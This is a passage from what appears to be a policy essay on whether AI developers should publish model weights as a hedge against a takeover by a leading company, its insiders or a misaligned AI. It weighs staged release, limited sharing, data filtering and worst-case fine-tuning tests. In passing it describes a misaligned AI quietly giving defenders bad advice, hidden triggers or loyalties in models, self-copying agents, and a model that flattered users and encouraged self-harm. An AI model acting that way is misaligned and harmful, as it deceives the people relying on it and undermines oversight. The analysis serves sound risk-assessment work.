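American officials and companies more often name China. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury's reply is that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". Axios' July article on the prisoner's dilemma connects this fear with open weights, noting that Chinese open models are closing the gap, though this is the journalists' explanation and not a developer's. Amodei mainly fears an authoritarian government with a stronger model, and he considers it "irrelevant" whether that government's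 developers publish their weights. A secret Chinese model would put as much pressure on an American company that wanted to pause as an equally capable open one.

An open release could lead a closed developer to weaken its own safeguards. AI News quotes a clause that OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025, which says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would make rigorous checks first. The clause applies to both open and closed models, but an open model is more likely to meet the description because users can remove its safeguards. OpenAI has tightened its practices since then and has not publicly cited an open model as a reason to relax them.

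## Choose what to release, when and to whom

Besides publishing the weights today or keeping them for ever, a developer with a strong model can publish them later, give them to a few governments or rival companies, or keep them and let vetted defenders use the model through its service. These options add different dangers and leave different people able to act if the developer, or its AI, turns hostile and cuts off access.

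| Option | Who could still use the model after a cut-off | Main danger it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate full release | Anyone with enough chips | Misuse, stray agents and closer rivals, with no time to prepare |
| Release after a delay | Anyone with enough chips, but the model is older | The same dangers, with some time to prepare |
| Weights shared with a few holders | The holders | Theft, or abuse by one of the holders |
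| Trusted access | Nobody | Misuse by a vetted user |
| No release | Nobody | None directly, but the leader's advantage stays intact |

### Trusted access and held weights

Defenders with trusted access can use a strong model only as long as the developer lets them. Executives planning a coup could close their accounts the night before. A misaligned AI running the service might leave the accounts open and give bad advice, which the defenders would find harder to notice than a lost account.

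Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow who used to lead public policy at the open-model company Stability AI, strongly supports open weights. But in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), he counts the power to suspend users among the safety benefits of closed models, because OpenAI and Anthropic can use it to shut out the Chinese military. The companies could suspend any other user just as easily.

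Trusted access is still useful before a crisis. If a maker of hospital equipment uses it to find and fix a flaw, the flaw stays fixed after the account closes. But defenders also need a model that nobody else can switch off so that they can respond to unforeseen attacks, as Hugging Face did in July with an open model running on its own machines.

Holding the weights is not enough if the holder rents its computers from the leader's cloud partner or has never run the model. A ministry can test this by disconnecting from the leader's services for a day and seeing whether its own copy can do the work it needs.

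### Sharing weights with a few holders

Giving the weights to a handful of governments and companies could provide much of the protection of an open release, because most of that protection comes from organisations that have many chips but no comparable model. A hospital or small state outside the group would have to rely on a member for help.

This option also does less damage to the chance of a pause because, as Bostrom suggests, a few holders may coordinate more easily than many. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose in an opinion article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users, for approved purposes in high-stakes fields. They compare this with restricted access to medical databases and say it would need careful new design.

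Much of the design would have to go into security. If each holder has a 5 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft is 23 per cent with five holders and 64 per cent with twenty. A theft could turn limited sharing into something like a full release, except that the thieves would have the model first and nobody else would have prepared.

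The choice of holders matters as much as their number. The leading company's government may be best able to stop a coup by the company, but it is also one of the groups best able to attempt a coup itself. If it were the only other holder, sharing the weights could make a government coup easier. Holders in several countries, some of them outside government, would be a better check.

They would also have to make sure the leader had given them its real model and not an older or weaker one. They could give their copy and the leader's service the same difficult tasks and compare the results. This would not reveal a hidden loyalty present in both, or whether the leader kept a better model for its own staff.

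### Release after a delay

Delaying a release gives people time to prepare for what criminals will be able to do with the model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It starts when a frontier model shows that a dangerous ability is coming and ends when that ability is widely available.

Toner argues that training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, but reaching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that tried to permanently stop everyone from getting a model with a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, would have to monitor more and more people and machines. Toner would rather accept that the ability will spread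 and use the time before it does.

For computer security, she suggests teaching the operators of power grids and similar systems what attacks to expect, building the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and preparing vaccines and treatments that work against many diseases. She is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.

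Developers can lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier as well as by ending it later. Trials that measure how much a model helps novices can reveal a coming danger before the ability has fully developed. Earlier detection is better for the hedge than later release, because spotting an ability three months sooner gives defenders as much extra notice as withholding the weights for three months, without making the released model any older.

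Holding back the weights means the model is older when it is released. A delay that weakens the hedge only slightly at an ordinary pace of progress could ruin it during explosive progress. Toner says that very fast progress might also overwhelm the defensive side of her plan, and that her argument is about misuse and does not cover takeover by AI.

A single developer cannot lengthen the buffer much. Mozilla estimates that open models are about four months behind the frontier. If a frontier developer held back its weights for a year, defenders would gain only about four months, because somebody else would probably publish an equally capable model by then.

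Even a short delay lets the developer try the model on a limited group. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recommends staged release because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

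### What it would take to release nothing

A single developer can easily keep its own weights private, but stopping everyone from publishing would be much harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those efforts partly worked because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training a frontier model, but not for copying a finished one.

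A successful ban would give the leader more freedom to pause, but it would leave everyone else without a model of their own to resist the leader. Whether that outcome is good or terrible depends on whether the leader is trustworthy.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer could publish more safely if the weights lacked the most dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed such knowledge from the training data so that the model never learned it. Filters and refusals are not a substitute, because a user can remove them.

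The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Before training, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list connected with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the total. In another version, a small language model checked the flagged documents for the final phase of training and let harmless ones back in. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

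Filtering has serious limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example by a search tool. The models were small, and the researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions that stood in for dangerous ones. Filtering also seems to remove precise knowledge but not general tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests, so there is little reason to expect it to remove unintended goals.

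An attacker with the right data could also undo the filtering cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing it in the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost less than $100. In their own experiment, they trained protein models on data that excluded viral proteins, then restored the missing ability in the largest model for about $80. The cost rose with model size, but even a thousandfold increase would not stop a state or a rich criminal group.

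Finding the right data may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the fairly harmless set of documents and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to create. Filtering may therefore stop amateurs, who most need a model's help, but do little against experts.

Researchers disagree about how much of this protection is real. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* may not come from the missing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, are more hopeful. They actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a model with only a billion parameters, and an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text to restore that knowledge as after filtering alone.

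Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and they doubt whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. This may not matter much for the hedge, because people resisting a takeover need a model that understands hacking but can mostly do without one that can redesign biological viruses. A developer could therefore filter out the biology and keep the rest.

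Vaccine researchers would then lose a useful tool. A method from the company AE Studio and Anthropic might avoid this. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, most of what it learns goes into the virology module, which the developer can later delete. One training run produced a model that could replace five models trained on separately filtered data. Its four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, and each can be kept or deleted, which allows 16 versions.

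A developer could use this method to publish a version without the virology module and give the full version to vetted laboratories or a few holders. The method also worked better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels, as is common in practice. It resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, so the doubts about filtering probably apply to it too. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers had not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions. Anthropic does not use the method in its products.

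### Testing the worst version of a model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the company tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

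OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the decision to release the model. The first was whether an attacker could bring it up to OpenAI's "High" level of danger, and the second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI altered the model as an attacker might. On nearly all of the company's tests, the altered model did no better than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level. It could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. In biology, other open models were already about as good on most tests. The company's safety group concluded that the model did not reach the High level, and OpenAI published it.

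OpenAI had also halved the text in several biology-related data sets before training. The model was still about as good at biology as one would expect without this step, so halving the data evidently has a very different effect from removing it.

Wallace and colleagues admit that they had little training data for some skills and used fairly simple tools, so a real attacker might do better. They also warn against judging each release only by how much danger it adds beyond that of the models already available. If every release is 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, none looks alarming, but after ten releases the danger has grown by 63 per cent.

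The bigger problem for the hedge is that OpenAI measured only the danger of releasing gpt-oss, not how much protection it would provide. The model was safe to publish because it was weak, which also made it a poor check on the leader. Brooks notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed and more capable model, two days later. A developer that publishes only models well behind the frontier will keep passing tests like this one but contribute little protection against a takeover.

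### Mandatory tests and who they favour

OpenAI chose to run these tests, and other developers did not have to do the same. Özcan and colleagues write that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable results. They note in an earlier report that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for compulsory safety tests covering hacking, biological and alignment risks. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree. He considers this possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

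Brooks fears that precautionary rules will favour closed companies even if they apply to everyone. A closed developer controls who uses its model and can add filters, so it can satisfy a licensing rule or limit its liability more easily than a developer whose model runs on other people's computers. He argues that if open models must always stay behind the frontier, everyone else will have to rent the best AI from a few firms. He wants governments to allow open models by default and restrict them only on good evidence of serious risk.

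Yet Brooks would accept a duty to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the results with bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI, and explain the decision. He and Amodei therefore disagree less about testing than about what should happen when a model fails. A closed developer can add monitoring and launch the model anyway, but an open developer cannot, so a result that delays a closed model can prevent the release of an open one. Treating them differently is fair if the dangers really differ, but it still leaves defenders with fewer models of their own.

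Amodei's proposal also leaves a gap, because tests before release do not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own staff, and a small group of insiders attempting a takeover would use that model. A government with the power to block releases could also block one that threatened its hold on power. Publishing the test results and letting several countries run the tests would make such a block harder to carry out quietly.

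### Whether anyone can promise to keep releasing

Released weights remain available, but people can rely on the hedge only if they expect developers to keep publishing new ones. Bostrom argues that a policy of openness that a developer can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI".

Developers changed course often in 2025 and 2026. Meta had been the best-known Western champion of open weights, but in 2025 it delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future models closed. In 2026 it launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights, according to Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up*. That October it published Muse Spark Open, which Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) called by far the strongest American open model at the time.

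Others narrowed what they shared. Alderson notes that Alibaba offered some new models first, or only, through its own service. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 required very large businesses to display the model's name, and the French company Mistral put varying conditions on commercial use. When Lambert wrote in mid-October, Mistral had announced its Large 4 model but not yet released the weights. DeepSeek, by contrast, made its licence more permissive.

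Some of these changes weaken the hedge more than others. Someone resisting a takeover would hardly worry about breaking a rule on displaying a product name, but could not use a model that only Alibaba can run.

The supply of strong open models has also depended on very few companies. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists four key releases between January and August 2026, all from Zhipu AI and Moonshot. Both companies are subject to Chinese policy, which could change. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also stressed security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance these goals. Mozilla reports that US officials debated banning open models and decided against it.

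A developer could make its promise more believable by giving up some of its control in advance. For example, it could deposit each new model with independent holders in several countries, with instructions to start using it if the developer cut off their access. Software suppliers already make similar arrangements, called escrow, to protect customers if the supplier fails. Plotters inside the developer could stop the deposits, but a missing deposit would be a warning.

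Binding promises of this kind might make the race less intense by assuring rivals a share of the gains, as Bostrom hopes, but they would also keep the race close, which would make pausing harder.

### Working through one decision

A developer deciding whether to publish can compare the danger the release removes with the danger it adds. Let *q* be the chance of a takeover by one system, or by the people who control it, if the developer does not publish. (The first worked example called this *p*.) Let *r* be the share of that chance the release removes, and *u* the danger it adds, counted in equally bad outcomes. Releasing the weights is better than keeping them if

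*q* × *r* > *u*.

Suppose *q* is 10 per cent and *u* is 1 per cent. (All numbers here are invented.) If *r* is 20 per cent, the release removes 2 percentage points of risk and adds 1, so the developer should publish. If *r* is 2 per cent, the release removes only 0.2 points, so the developer should not publish. The risk removed equals the risk added when *r* is 10 per cent.

*r* depends on the four conditions for a useful release: the model arrives in time, runs at scale, helps defenders and acts independently. Someone who gives each condition a 67 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, gets an *r* of about 20 per cent, while someone who gives each a 38 per cent chance gets about 2 per cent. People who differ moderately about each condition can therefore reach opposite decisions.

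They may also disagree because they fear different things. Suppose the 10 per cent is made up of a 4 per cent chance of capture by a small group and a 6 per cent chance of takeover by a misaligned AI, and that a release removes 30 per cent of the first and 5 per cent of the second. The release then removes 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 percentage points, more than it adds. Someone who thinks the whole 10 per cent comes from misaligned AI would expect it to remove only half a point, and would keep the weights private.

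A release that passes this test may not be the best option. With an *r* of 20 per cent, publishing makes the world 1 point safer. Sharing the weights with five holders would make it 1.2 points safer if that gave an *r* of 15 per cent and a *u* of 0.3 per cent.

Uncertainty is a reason to wait, because the developer cannot take back weights after publishing them. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Publishing now would remove 1.1 points of risk on average and add 1, for a gain of 0.1. If a few months of testing would reveal the true value, the developer could publish only if *r* were 20 per cent, for an expected gain of 0.5. Waiting would then be better unless the delay reduced that gain by more than 0.4 points, which it might if the leader were improving very fast.

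### Signs that should change the decision

Both *r* and *u* depend on what other models are available. If another developer has already released an equally good open model, a new one changes little beyond adding some variety. Other signs are easy enough to watch for, but people cannot respond to all of them once the weights are out.

| Sign | Effect | What people can still do after release |
|---|---|---|
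| The leader speeds up or keeps its models private for longer | Lowers *r* | Publish or share newer models sooner |
| Organisations with many chips install the model and practise with it | Raises *r* | Bring in more organisations |
| Investigators find a hidden trigger | Lowers *r* | Warn users and switch to another model |
| Fine-tuning gives the model a dangerous biological ability | Raises *u* | Strengthen defences, but not remove the ability |
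| Agents using the model can earn enough to multiply | Raises *u* | Find copies and make it harder for them to rent computers |
| Closed developers agree to pause if others do | Raises *u* | Persuade open developers to hold back their next models |

Developers should spend most of their testing time before release on the model's biological and self-copying abilities, including in versions they have deliberately fine-tuned to be dangerous. Installing the model and practising with it can wait until after release, but not for long, because the leader keeps improving.
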